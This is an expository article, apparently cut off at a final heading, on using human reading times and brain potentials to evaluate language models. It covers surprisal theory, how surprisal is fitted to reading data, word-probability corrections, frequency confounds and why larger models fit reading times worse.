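# Human reading data as a test of how language models process text

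## Reading measures, brain potentials and the inside of a language model

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people understand and produce language, and much of its evidence comes from timing. People read long words more slowly than short ones, rare words more slowly than common ones, and words that are unlikely in context more slowly than words they could have guessed. The differences are often only a few milliseconds, too small for the reader to notice. Researchers now mostly use language models to estimate how likely a word is in its context. These models assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text.

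Researchers usually use language models to study how people read. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, used 409 sets of word probabilities from language models to test a theory of human reading. Some recent work instead uses data from people to study the models. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, compared reading times and brain responses with the predictions available at each layer of 21 models, and concluded that large models are more human-like internally than their final outputs suggest. It is not obvious that measurements of people can support this conclusion about models.

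### From eye movements to reading times

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade), taking in very little during the jump. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a review that also covers reading, gives the classic figures: a fixation lasts 225 to 250 milliseconds, a saccade covers seven to nine letters, 10 to 15% of saccades go backwards, and readers never look directly at about 30% of the words. Researchers call the backward saccades regressions, a term unrelated to statistical regression. Readers get useful letter information from only 18 to 20 character spaces around the point of fixation, most of them to its right, but this is enough to pick up many short words without looking directly at them.

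These numbers vary a good deal with the text and the laboratory. *OneStop* (Berzak and colleagues, 2025) reports an average fixation of 192 milliseconds and a backward movement in 23% of cases for the ordinary-reading part of a large English dataset. Some of the variation also comes from how the data are processed. An eye tracker is a camera that records gaze position, typically 500 or 1,000 times a second. Software then groups the samples into fixations and assigns each fixation to a word. *Eye-tracking-while-reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026) notes that setting the minimum fixation length at 50 milliseconds rather than 150 produces different fixations, which changes the values of every measure based on them.

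Now follow one reader through a sentence from Timkey and colleagues: "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Up to "dog", the natural reading is that the hiker came across a dog. The word "was" rules that out, since the hiker turns out to have learned something about the dog. A sentence whose beginning invites a reading that a later word rules out is a garden-path sentence. Suppose the reader's eyes land on "hiker" for 220 milliseconds, "found" for 240, "dog" for 200 and "was" for 260. Then they jump back to "found" (230), go on to "dog" (190) and "was" (180), and finally move past it to "delightful", where they rest twice (210 and 150) before "companion". The durations are invented, but ordinary. They produce these measures, in milliseconds:

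| Word | First fixation | Gaze duration | Go-past time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| found | 240 | 240 | 240 | 470 |
| dog | 200 | 200 | 200 | 390 |
| was | 260 | 260 | 860 | 440 |
| delightful | 210 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

Gaze duration is the total time the eyes rest on a word before first leaving it, so the gaze duration for "delightful" includes both of its fixations. Go-past time runs from the first fixation on a word until the eyes move past it to the right, including any rereading. For "was", it is 260 + 230 + 190 + 180. Total reading time adds up every fixation on the word itself, whenever it happens.

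This reader's gaze duration on "was" suggests little difficulty, but the go-past time was more than three times that for "found". The same 420 milliseconds of rereading count towards "was" in one measure and towards "found" and "dog" in another. A model can therefore match one measure of how long people took over a word and miss another. Timkey and colleagues also separate first passes by where the eyes go next. Their forward reading time is the gaze duration in only those trials where the eyes then move on to the right, and their "regressions out" is the share of first passes that end in a jump backwards. This reader's first pass on "was" would be left out of forward reading time and counted as one regression out.

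A word that the reader skips has no gaze duration, so eye-tracking data are sparse for articles and pronouns, which readers often skip. Difficulty with one word often lengthens the reading time of the next, an effect called spillover, so analysts also have to account for the preceding words.

### Button presses and forced choices

In self-paced reading, which needs no camera, the text appears as dashes, and each button press reveals the next word and hides the previous one. The time between presses is the reading time for each word. The method works over the internet, but readers cannot look back, and Timkey and colleagues object that a single number per word then mixes several stages of processing. In *A-maze of Natural Stories*, Boyce and Levy (2023) add that the times are noisier than eye-tracking times and more prone to spillover. This makes sense because readers can press the button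 before they have finished processing a word.

At each step of the Maze task, the participant sees two candidates, say "dog" and "although" after "The hiker found the", and must choose the one that continues the sentence. The measure is the time to the correct choice. To choose with confidence, people have to fit each word into the sentence before they go on, and Boyce and Levy found that the difficulty shows up mostly on the word that causes it. However, nobody reads like this outside a laboratory. In the traditional version, a mistake ended the sentence. Boyce and Levy let participants correct the mistake and continue, which made the task usable for stories of a thousand words. They also used a language model to generate the wrong answers by finding words that are very improbable in the context. These human data therefore depend partly on a language model, which is relevant when the same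 data are used to rank models.

### Brain potentials

An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage changes produced by neurons. The response to a single word is much smaller than the background activity. To isolate it, researchers mark when each word appears, cut out the signal that follows, and average many of these segments. Activity unrelated to the words varies between segments and tends to cancel out, leaving an event-related potential (ERP).

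Researchers name the peaks and troughs of an ERP by polarity and timing, as *A mapping-knowledge-domain analysis of ERP research on language processing* explains. The N400 is a negative response about 400 milliseconds after a word, and the P600 is a positive one at about 600. *Languagelike-Specificity of Event-Related Potentials From a Minimalist Program Perspective* lists "The cat will bake", which goes wrong in meaning, as a standard trigger for the N400, and "The blouse was on ironed", which goes wrong in grammar, as one for the P600. Even without an outright error, the N400 varies by degrees with how probable a word is, so it can be compared with a model's probabilities. To get a single number for each word in one dataset, Kuribayashi and colleagues averaged the voltage at a central electrode between 300 and 500 milliseconds.

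In natural reading, the eyes typically reach the next word after about 200 milliseconds, so a word's gaze duration often ends well before the N400, the brain's response to that word, peaks. There is therefore no reason to expect one predictor to fit both measures equally well.

### The main corpora

Researchers collect these measures on two sorts of text. In a planned experiment, they write pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and compare the reading times. In a corpus study, people read ordinary prose. According to Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2024) in *PoTeC*, planned sentences support conclusions about causes but cover only a few constructions, while natural text covers a broad range but may never contain the rare construction that would distinguish between two theories. For *The Natural Stories Corpus*, Futrell, Gibson and colleagues (2017) tried to get some of the advantages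 of both by editing ten existing texts, including fairy tales and encyclopedia articles, to contain many rare constructions while still sounding fluent.

Comparisons with language models often use the same few English corpora. Most of the sizes below come from Futrell and colleagues and from Riccio and Maturo's *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026). The Maze figure comes from *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026).

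| Corpus | Material | Method | Readers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 10 edited stories | self-paced reading | 181 | 10,256 |
| Natural Stories | the same stories | Maze task | 95 | 10,256 |
| Dundee | British newspaper editorials | eye tracking | 10 | 51,501 |
| Provo | 55 short passages | eye tracking | 84 | 2,745 |
| MECO (English, first wave) | 12 encyclopedic texts | eye tracking | 46 | 2,107 |
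| UCL | 361 sentences from novels | self-paced reading | 62 after exclusions | 4,957 |
| UCL | 205 of those sentences | eye tracking | 37 after exclusions | 1,931 |
| OneStop (ordinary reading) | 30 news articles, two versions each | eye tracking | 180 | 35,188 |

Dundee has more words than Provo but fewer readers. Provo also comes with human predictability norms, which measure how predictable people find each word. The UCL corpus also has ERP data, so researchers can compare three methods on the same material. English is only a small part of MECO, the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus. *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* (Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) added 654 readers from 16 sites and brought the total to 21 languages. The expansion was meant to address the field's heavy reliance on English, which was the subject of 57.5% of eye-movement studies of reading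 between 2000 and 2018.

Human reading data usually comes from readers of English, many of them students. It is also usually averaged. Kuribayashi and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, average each word's reading times over all readers before comparing them with a model, so the resulting profile may not match any one reader.

### Inside a language model

The models in these studies are mostly transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer starts by splitting the text into tokens. A common word such as "dog" is usually one token, and a rarer word may be two or three. Each token is converted into a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update from two things, the vector as it stands and the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and adds the update to the vector:

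state after layer *i* = state after layer *i* − 1 + update from layer *i*

The running vector is the model's internal state at that position (also called the hidden state or the residual stream). After the last layer, the model converts this state into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both are old and small by present standards, but their weights are public, which outside researchers need to examine the internal states.

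A standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so "was" gets as many steps of computation as "the". Unlike a human reader, the model does not slow down or go back to reread. It has no equivalent of reading time, so any comparison with human reading times must use a quantity derived from the model instead.

The usual choice is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

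surprisal(word) = −log₂ *p*(word | context)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A word with probability 1/4 therefore has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 1/100 has about 6.6 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a word consists of several tokens, their surprisals add up, so a first token with probability 1/4 and a second with probability 1/2 make 3 bits. Surprisal theory, which dates back to John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008), is the hypothesis that the effort of processing a word rises linearly with its surprisal for the reader. To test it, researchers use the model's probability in place of the reader's and measure by regression how closely reading times follow surprisal.

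A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, but surprisal uses only the probability of the word that came next. It also doesn't capture how the model computed that probability, so two models with quite different internals can assign identical surprisal to every word in a corpus. Some researchers therefore also decode predictions from intermediate layers, with a technique called the logit lens, or use the internal states themselves as predictors of the human data.

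### Claims about information, layers and causes

An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model computes internally, where, and with what effect on its output. In the hiker example, one possible claim is that after the model has processed the text as far as "dog", its internal state holds the information that "dog" could be the subject of a new clause. To support this, a researcher would train a simple classifier to recover that information from the state. Another possible claim is that the model computes this at layer 8 and not at layer 3, which requires comparing the states or the decoded predictions across layers. A third is that a particular feature, a direction or unit in the state that represents one property of the text, raises the probability of "was". Testing this requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature and observes the output.

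One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a state may hold information that no later layer uses, and a prediction may change at layer 8 without any sign of which part of the layer changed it.

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. For example, two devices that add whole numbers, one by counting up and the other by looking the answer up in a table, are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Either could be implemented in gears or silicon. Kuribayashi and colleagues place surprisal theory, which holds that readers continually predict what comes next and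 need more effort to process unpredictable words, at the computational level. Claims about information, layers and causes inside a model belong mostly to the algorithmic level. One could not tell from a list of correct sums which adding device produced it, and a close match between surprisal and reading times may likewise not show whether the model and human readers process text by the same steps.

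Eye trackers, buttons and electrodes record how people process text, and the language model's internal states have no influence on those recordings. Researchers can test whether a feature raises the model's probability of "was" by intervening on the feature directly, without human readers. Reading times or brain potentials can therefore confirm or refute a claim about the model only if some further premise connects the two. This raises the questions of what that premise could be and whether any evidence supports it.

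## How surprisal is fitted to reading times, and how much it explains

Written as an equation, surprisal theory is a straight line:

effort(word) = *a* × surprisal(word) + *b*

The slope *a* is positive, and the baseline *b* can depend on the preceding text but not on the word itself. Researchers use a language model's surprisal in place of the reader's, so any test of the theory also tests how well the model's probabilities approximate the reader's. Cotterell (2026) argues in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that no reading data could contradict the theory unless the reader's probabilities are independently constrained.

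### Why effort might follow the logarithm of probability

The two classic derivations both start from sentence structures. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, set them side by side. Hale (2001) imagined a reader who keeps track of every grammatical structure compatible with the words so far, each with its own probability. A new word rules some of them out, and surprisal measures how much probability goes with them:

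surprisal = −log₂ (probability of structures possible after the word ÷ probability of structures possible before it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The hiker found the dog", structures in which the hiker came across a dog have 90% of the probability, and structures in which "the dog" begins a new clause have the other 10%. If the next word is "was", it rules out the whole 90%. It also rules out the new clauses that continue with some other word, such as "had", which might make up nine tenths of the remaining 10%. That leaves 1% of the probability, so the surprisal of "was" is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits.

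Levy (2008) started from a change in belief. The reader has one probability distribution over structures before "was" and another after it, and a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

divergence = sum over structures of *p*(after) × log₂ (*p*(after) ÷ *p*(before))

In the example, the surviving structures held 1% of the probability and now hold all of it, so each has become 100 times as probable. Every term therefore has the same logarithm, log₂ 100, and the divergence is again 6.6 bits. The divergence always equals the surprisal, as long as each complete structure determines the words it contains.

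Hale and Levy relied on different assumptions to link surprisal to effort. Hale assumed that people use the rules of a grammar directly, so surprisal has to come from a model with explicit sentence structures. Levy assumed that the brain represents probabilities as levels of neural activation, so a larger change of belief takes a larger physical change. On Levy's account, sentence structures affect effort only through the probability of the next word, so any model that supplies this probability can be used. This is the justification for taking surprisal from a transformer, which has no explicit grammar.

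*The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (Smith and Levy, 2013) added a derivation that doesn't require sentence structures. It assumes that people process a word as a series of small fragments and take longer on less predictable ones. The fragments' probabilities multiply to give the word's probability, while their processing times add up. If there are many fragments, each is nearly certain given those before it, and over such a narrow range of probabilities, almost any smooth curve relating processing time to probability is close to a straight line. The word's total processing time then rises in proportion to its surprisal, whatever the shape of that curve. So even a perfectly logarithmic effect would be compatible with several mechanisms.

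A linear relationship between surprisal and reading time would, however, count against a simple guessing model, in which readers guess each word in advance and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they are wrong. In that model, average reading time depends on probability itself, not on its logarithm. A guesser will miss a word with probability 1/1,000 and a word with probability 1/10,000 almost every time, and so take about equally long over them. But their surprisals differ by 3.3 bits, as much as those of a word with probability 1 and a word with probability 1/10.

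### The regression and the fit gain

Long words and rare words also tend to be less predictable. To separate the effects of length, frequency and predictability, researchers compare two regressions. The baseline predicts reading times from the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, which are there because of spillover. The second regression adds the surprisal of the same three words:

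time(*t*) = constant + *a*₀S(*t*) + *a*₁S(*t*−1) + *a*₂S(*t*−2)
 + *b*₀L(*t*) + *b*₁L(*t*−1) + *b*₂L(*t*−2)
 + *c*₀F(*t*) + *c*₁F(*t*−1) + *c*₂F(*t*−2) + error

S is the word's surprisal in bits, and L is its length in characters. F is the negative logarithm of the word's overall frequency, so it is high for rare words. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used these predictors. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same set, with the word's position in the document added.

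For each word, a regression gives a predicted time and a bell curve around it. The higher the curve at the time people actually took, the better the prediction. The fit gain is the average improvement in the logarithm of that height:

ΔLL = average over words of [log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal]

Both groups estimated the coefficients on nine tenths of the words and computed the fit gain on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested every tenth. A predictor that only picks up noise will have a fit gain around zero or negative on words not used for estimation.

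In an example from Smith and Levy, people asked to complete "The children went outside to" write "play" more than 90% of the time, but they almost never do so after "My brother came inside to". Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 1/256, which give surprisals of about 0.15 and 8 bits. With illustrative slopes of 3 milliseconds per bit for the word itself and 1 millisecond per bit for spillover onto the next word, the regression predicts that readers will spend about 24 milliseconds longer on "play" in the second sentence than in the first, and about 8 milliseconds longer on the word after it.

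The baseline gives nearly the same prediction in both cases because the word is the same. Suppose it predicts 212 milliseconds for both, while the regression with surprisal predicts 200 for the first sentence and 224 for the second. If readers of the second sentence average 230 milliseconds, the baseline is off by 18 and the regression with surprisal by 6. With a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds around both predictions, this word contributes (18² − 6²) ÷ (2 × 30²) = 0.16 to the average. Most words contribute much less, and some contribute negative amounts because surprisal moved the prediction further from the observed time.

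### Evidence for a straight line

Smith and Levy used the gaze durations of the ten Dundee readers (166,522 data points) and self-paced reading times from students who read passages of American English (51,552 data points). Their regression could fit any smooth curve, and the fitted curve was logarithmic from near-certain words down to one-in-a-million words. Adding a quadratic term, which would have shown a bend, did not improve the fit. In eye tracking, the slowdown from an improbable word began on the word itself and extended to the next one. In self-paced reading, it began only on the next word and lasted for two more, but the total slowdown was nearly the same. Nine of the ten Dundee readers showed a clear effect individually.

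They estimated the probabilities mainly from counts of three-word sequences, and said they did not consider this a theory of how people predict. A model with no layers or hidden states was enough to reveal the effect, so finding the same effect with a transformer's surprisal is not evidence about what happens inside the transformer.

Wilcox and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside English, using eleven of the MECO languages from five language families. Adding surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual model, significantly improved the fit to gaze duration in every language. The improvement was largest in Russian and Dutch and smaller in Spanish, English and Hebrew, and the amount of training data did not explain the differences. Regressions that allowed a curved relationship between surprisal and reading time did no better than linear ones.

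They also tried contextual entropy, the average surprisal of all the words that could come next. Replacing surprisal with entropy worsened the fit in seven of the eleven languages. Using both improved the fit over surprisal alone in eight languages, but significantly in only three. Readers may plan ahead for difficult words to some extent, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that surprisal affects reading times.

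Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether reading time rises linearly with surprisal, in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. They combined six English datasets from eye tracking, self-paced reading and the Maze task, with over 2.2 million data points, and took word probabilities from five language models. They compared regressions in which reading time depended on raw probability, on surprisal, or on surprisal raised to the power 1/2, 3/4, 4/3 or 2. Across all datasets and models, plain surprisal predicted new data best and raw probability worst. A regression that could fit any curve did not significantly improve on plain surprisal.

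Neighbouring powers of surprisal fit almost as well, though, and the best power varied. It was 4/3 for the self-paced reading times from Natural Stories, and 2 when surprisal came from GPT-3. Shain and colleagues give little weight to the GPT-3 result because the much smaller GPT-2 fit the reading times better overall, and because GPT-3 may have seen the texts in training. The data are therefore stronger evidence against reading time being proportional to raw probability than against a slight curve in the relation between reading time and surprisal.

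The main evidence against a logarithmic effect comes from Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), who found that reading times were linear in raw probability. They used carefully matched sentences in a self-paced reading experiment with 216 participants, and their analysis of earlier eye-tracking studies gave the same result. They estimated probabilities with a cloze task, in which people write down the next word and a word's probability is the share of people who choose it. Unless the number of participants is enormous, this task cannot distinguish a probability of 1/1,000 from 1/10,000, and the two theories differ most at such low probabilities. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with GPT-2 probabilities, a logarithmic effect fitted the data better. Buggy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, then repeated the study with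 eye tracking and also found a logarithmic effect.

On the Provo corpus, where every word has cloze data (people's guesses at the next word), GPT-2 surprisal predicted gaze durations and go-past times significantly better than cloze surprisal did. Shain and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 does better because its estimates distinguish between different degrees of low probability.

### A reliable effect and a small one

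In the eleven languages Wilcox and colleagues studied, each bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the gaze duration of the word itself and up to 2 milliseconds to that of the next word. They cite Smith and Levy's estimate of 3.75 milliseconds per bit for English. At that rate, a word with a one-in-a-million probability in its context would take about 75 milliseconds longer to read than a fully predictable one, though few pairs of words in ordinary text differ that much in surprisal. The average gaze duration in *OneStop* is about 213 milliseconds, so an increase of 3 milliseconds is about 1.4%. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports a similar increase in total reading time for Spanish, about 1.3% per bit after controls for word length and frequency.

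The fit gains for gaze duration with mGPT were between 0.012 and 0.040 in all eleven languages. These numbers mean little by themselves, but for a regression with normally distributed errors they convert approximately into variance:

share of remaining variance explained ≈ 1 − *e*^(−2ΔLL)

Surprisal explains roughly 2 to 8% of the variance in reading times that word length and frequency leave unexplained. A fit gain of 0.012 corresponds to 2.4% of that variance, and a gain of 0.040 to 7.7%. These figures are for times averaged over the 29 to 54 readers in each language. Surprisal would explain a smaller share of the variance in a single reader's times, which vary much more for reasons unrelated to the text.

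An effect of this size is easy to detect with hundreds of thousands of data points, and it recurs across languages and methods, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the variation in reading times is still unexplained, and researchers who rank language models by fit gain are comparing differences within a few percent of the variance. The overall fit also doesn't show particular failures. For instance, surprisal greatly underestimates how much readers slow down in garden-path sentences, but these sentences are too rare in ordinary prose to lower the fit much.

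### Skipped words

Researchers differ in how they handle skipped words, which have no gaze duration. Smith and Levy left them out, as did Kajikawa and colleagues. Wilcox and colleagues counted each skip as zero milliseconds and included it in the average.

Whether skipped words are left out or counted as zero can change the size of an effect considerably. Suppose that four of ten readers skip a predictable word and the other six look at it for 210 milliseconds. Two readers skip an unpredictable word and the other eight look at it for 220. Without the skips, the averages are 210 and 220 milliseconds, a difference of 10. With each skip counted as zero, they are 126 and 176, a difference of 50. Most of that 50-millisecond difference comes from how many readers skipped each word.

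The eleven-language results show signs of this. Reading times were shorter on words that followed a long word, which Wilcox and colleagues tentatively attribute to readers skipping more often after a long word. Their estimate of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal may therefore combine longer looks with fewer skips, in unknown proportions. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) separates the two by fitting another regression to the share of readers who skip a word.

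However, skipping cannot be the whole explanation. Smith and Levy found their effect in words that people did look at, and the total slowdown was nearly the same in self-paced reading, where nobody can skip a word.

### Getting from tokens to words

Most recent studies calculate a word's surprisal by adding up the surprisals of its tokens. Pimentel and Meister (2024) show in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that this is slightly wrong for GPT-2 and many other models, because their tokens indicate where a word begins but not where it ends. After "She saw the", the token for "mark" could be the whole word or the start of "marker" or "marked", so its probability covers all of these.

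The correction uses the probability that the next token starts a new word (or that the text ends):

*p*(word) = *p*(its tokens) × *p*(new word starts after them) ÷ *p*(new word starts before them)

Suppose the token "mark" has probability 0.02 after "the". The probability that a new word starts next is 0.98 after "the" and 0.70 after "mark". The corrected probability of "mark" is then 0.02 × 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.014. This raises its surprisal from 5.6 to 6.1 bits, which at 3 milliseconds per bit adds about 1.5 milliseconds to the predicted reading time.

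Pimentel and Meister list several well-known studies that used uncorrected surprisal values, including the one by Shain and colleagues. They recomputed surprisal for two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and repeated the standard analysis on four English datasets. The correction increased the fit gain slightly. The increase was significant for only a few individual models but consistent across all the models, and it did not change the earlier conclusions. The correction matters more when comparing models whose fit gains are close.

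*On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (Giulianelli et al., 2024) defines surprisal over stretches of characters. Researchers can then choose the region of text that suits the reading measure, regardless of how the model divides the text into tokens.

### Word frequency and nearby words

Frequency is a more serious problem. Rare words usually have low probability in context too, so a model's surprisal partly reflects how rare a word is in general. The relation is exact if both quantities come from the same probability distribution:

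surprisal in context = F − PMI

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the number of bits by which context reduces a word's surprisal. In eleven languages, Opedal and colleagues (2024) found that F predicted reading times better than surprisal in context did.

They took surprisal from mGPT but frequency from a database of word counts, and this mismatch can change the estimate of how much context helps predict a word. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The soup was seasoned with", followed by "salt" or "coriander". With frequencies from the database, the context makes both words easier to predict by about the same amount, 11.7 bits for "salt" and 11.5 for "coriander". With frequencies estimated from mGPT itself, the context helps much more with "coriander" (22.9 bits) than with "salt" (16.7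 bits).

Hopton and colleagues estimated word frequencies by having mGPT generate text and recording the probability of every word at each position. This gave much more stable estimates than counting the words that appeared. When they repeated the comparison on gaze durations, PMI predicted them better than before, but frequency was still a stronger predictor than surprisal in context. Their baseline contained no word properties, so some of the effect attributed to frequency may be due to length, since frequent words tend to be short. The generated text also over-represented Hebrew, Greek and Russian, although one version of the method corrects for this.

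This is compatible with the positive fit gains in the earlier studies, because frequency can be the better predictor when each is used alone while surprisal still improves a regression that already contains frequency. How much of the effect is attributed to each depends partly on how the regression is written. Suppose the slopes are 3 milliseconds per bit for surprisal and 1 for F. Because surprisal equals F − PMI, the same regression can be written with slopes of 4 for F and −3 for PMI. The predictions are identical, but frequency now appears four times as important. The fit gain over a baseline with frequency avoids this ambiguity, because it measures only what surprisal explains beyond frequency.

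The remaining effect comes from context, but the context need not be long. When *From Exposure to Expectation* restricted mGPT to the previous three words, the standardised effect of surprisal was 0.050, about two thirds of the 0.073 found with the previous twenty. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) found that common two-word and three-word sequences are easier to read even when full-context surprisal is the same. Readers therefore seem more sensitive to the immediately preceding words than surprisal theory implies.

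Kajikawa and colleagues varied the context of four GPT-2 models from 1 to 1,023 tokens and measured how well the models' surprisal fit reading times in four English datasets. In most datasets, the fit peaked slightly at two to four tokens, declined, and then rose to its highest level at around 500 to 1,000. To find out what the distant text contributed, they replaced repeated mentions of people and things in the model's input with pronouns, which made it harder to tell who or what each one referred to, but kept the human reading times for the original text. The advantage of long contexts fell by 20 to 40%, clearly more than after a control change to the text. Part of the fit therefore depends on information about who and what the text is about, which word frequencies and short word sequences cannot supply. The experiment changed only the model's input, so it does not show where in the model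 that information is or how the model uses it.

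## Why larger models often fit reading times worse

If reading times follow the reader's surprisal, one would expect a better language model to predict them better. The first studies found exactly that. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) compared n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability by counting short word sequences, with recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. They measured the quality of each model by its perplexity:

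perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if there were 100 equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The lower a model's perplexity, the better its surprisal fit reading times, and the relationship was nearly linear.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that larger models fit reading times worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. They tested 17 transformers from three families (four GPT-2 models, five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models), with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Models in the same family share their training data and most of their design, so they differ mainly in size. Within every family, each step up in size made the fit worse on both the self-paced reading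 times from Natural Stories and the go-past times from Dundee.

The effect is large compared with the fit gains. In Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, the smallest OPT model had a perplexity of 109 on Natural Stories and the 66-billion-parameter model had 49, a difference of about 1.2 bits per word. The larger model's fit gain was half that of the smaller one. On Dundee it was a third lower, though the 13-billion-parameter model did worst. They found the same general trend when they added LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3. Surprisal from the largest models still predicts reading times, but it adds less to the regression than surprisal from a small model does.

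### Names, rare words and a steeper slope

To find out which words caused the trend, Oh and Schuler labelled every word by part of speech, place in the sentence structure and whether it belonged to a name. As perplexity fell, the errors grew fastest on names in both corpora and all three model families, followed by other nouns and adjectives. The largest models typically gave these words over 2 bits less surprisal than the smallest did, and the regressions underestimated how long people took to read them. "Presley" is almost certain after "Elvis" for a large model, but earlier experiments had found that people take longer to read names than common nouns.

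The larger models made the opposite error on modal verbs such as "would" and on conjunctions, predicting too much reading time. They gave modals about the same surprisal as the small models did. The error came from the regression, which has to use a single slope for all words, so a change in the surprisal of names can worsen the prediction for words whose surprisal has not changed. As an invented example, suppose that a name and a modal each take readers 15 milliseconds longer than the baseline predicts. A small model gives both 5 bits of surprisal, so a slope of 3 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A large model gives the modal 5 bits but the name only 2. The best single slope is now about 3.6 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 7 milliseconds for the name and 18 for the modal.

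In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced most of the trend to rare words. They added a fourth model family, Pythia, and two more eye-tracking corpora: Provo, and GECO, which records people reading an Agatha Christie novel. They divided the words of each corpus into fifths by frequency, and in all four corpora the inverse scaling was steepest in the rarest fifth. Their baseline already included word frequency, so the result is not simply due to a missing control for it.

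### The turning point during training

*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) resolved much of the conflict with the 2018 result by following models through training. It used the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, with copies saved during training. Most of the models fit reading times best after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point, there was no systematic difference between large and small models. The fit then declined, and by the end of training each model fit worse than all the smaller ones.

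They also trained a series of smaller models for 10,000 steps. The best fit in this series came from a model with two layers and vectors of 192 numbers, and smaller ones did worse. Fit improves with model quality up to a point, then declines. The early studies probably looked at models that had not reached that point.

Oh and colleagues (2024) tracked surprisal values during training and found that all the Pythia models learn to predict frequent words first, in about the first 256 steps, and then gradually rarer ones. This improves the fit to reading times until about step 1,000, because people also find some rare words more predictable than others. From step 2,000 onwards, the larger models become better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words, and their predictions of reading times get worse.

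The two-billion-token peak comes well after a model has had a human amount of experience with language. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that a typical English-speaking child has experienced no more than 100 million words by the age of 12. The peak comes at well over ten times that. (The developers of Llama 3 used as many as 15 trillion words.) The peak reflects how these transformers learn from this kind of text, and there is no particular reason to expect a different design to peak at the same point.

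Oh and Linzen argue that large models contain much more knowledge than most readers have. In one Provo passage, Llama 3 assigned high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington. Most of the 41 people who had to guess the same word wrote something else. There is also some evidence from specialist texts that training a model on a certain amount of biology or physics improves its fit to the reading times of people with that expertise, but too much makes it worse.

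However, none of these studies controlled what the readers knew. Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary, and suggest a more direct experiment in which people read sentences containing facts and then fill in a questionnaire about which facts they already knew. If the explanation is right, a large model should predict reading times well for readers who knew a fact and underpredict them for those who did not.

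### Were the test texts in the training data?

Researchers also had to rule out leakage as an explanation. Most texts in the reading corpora are available online. If a model's training data included them, and larger models memorise more, that alone could make larger models' surprisal unrealistically low.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched for passages from five reading corpora in Pythia's training data and in an open reconstruction of GPT-2's. For each passage, they found the longest stretch of tokens that also occurred in the training data. Only some Provo passages occurred in full in both datasets. Most of the heavily overlapping Provo passages appeared fewer than ten times in hundreds of billions of tokens.

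They then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 21 billion tokens that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five corpora. When the researchers trained these models further on the test texts, the largest model's fit worsened most. Leakage would therefore exaggerate inverse scaling, but inverse scaling also occurs without it. The search could not detect paraphrases, so some indirect leakage is possible. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the larger models' advantage on rare words comes mainly from memorising these passages.

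### How much context do readers use?

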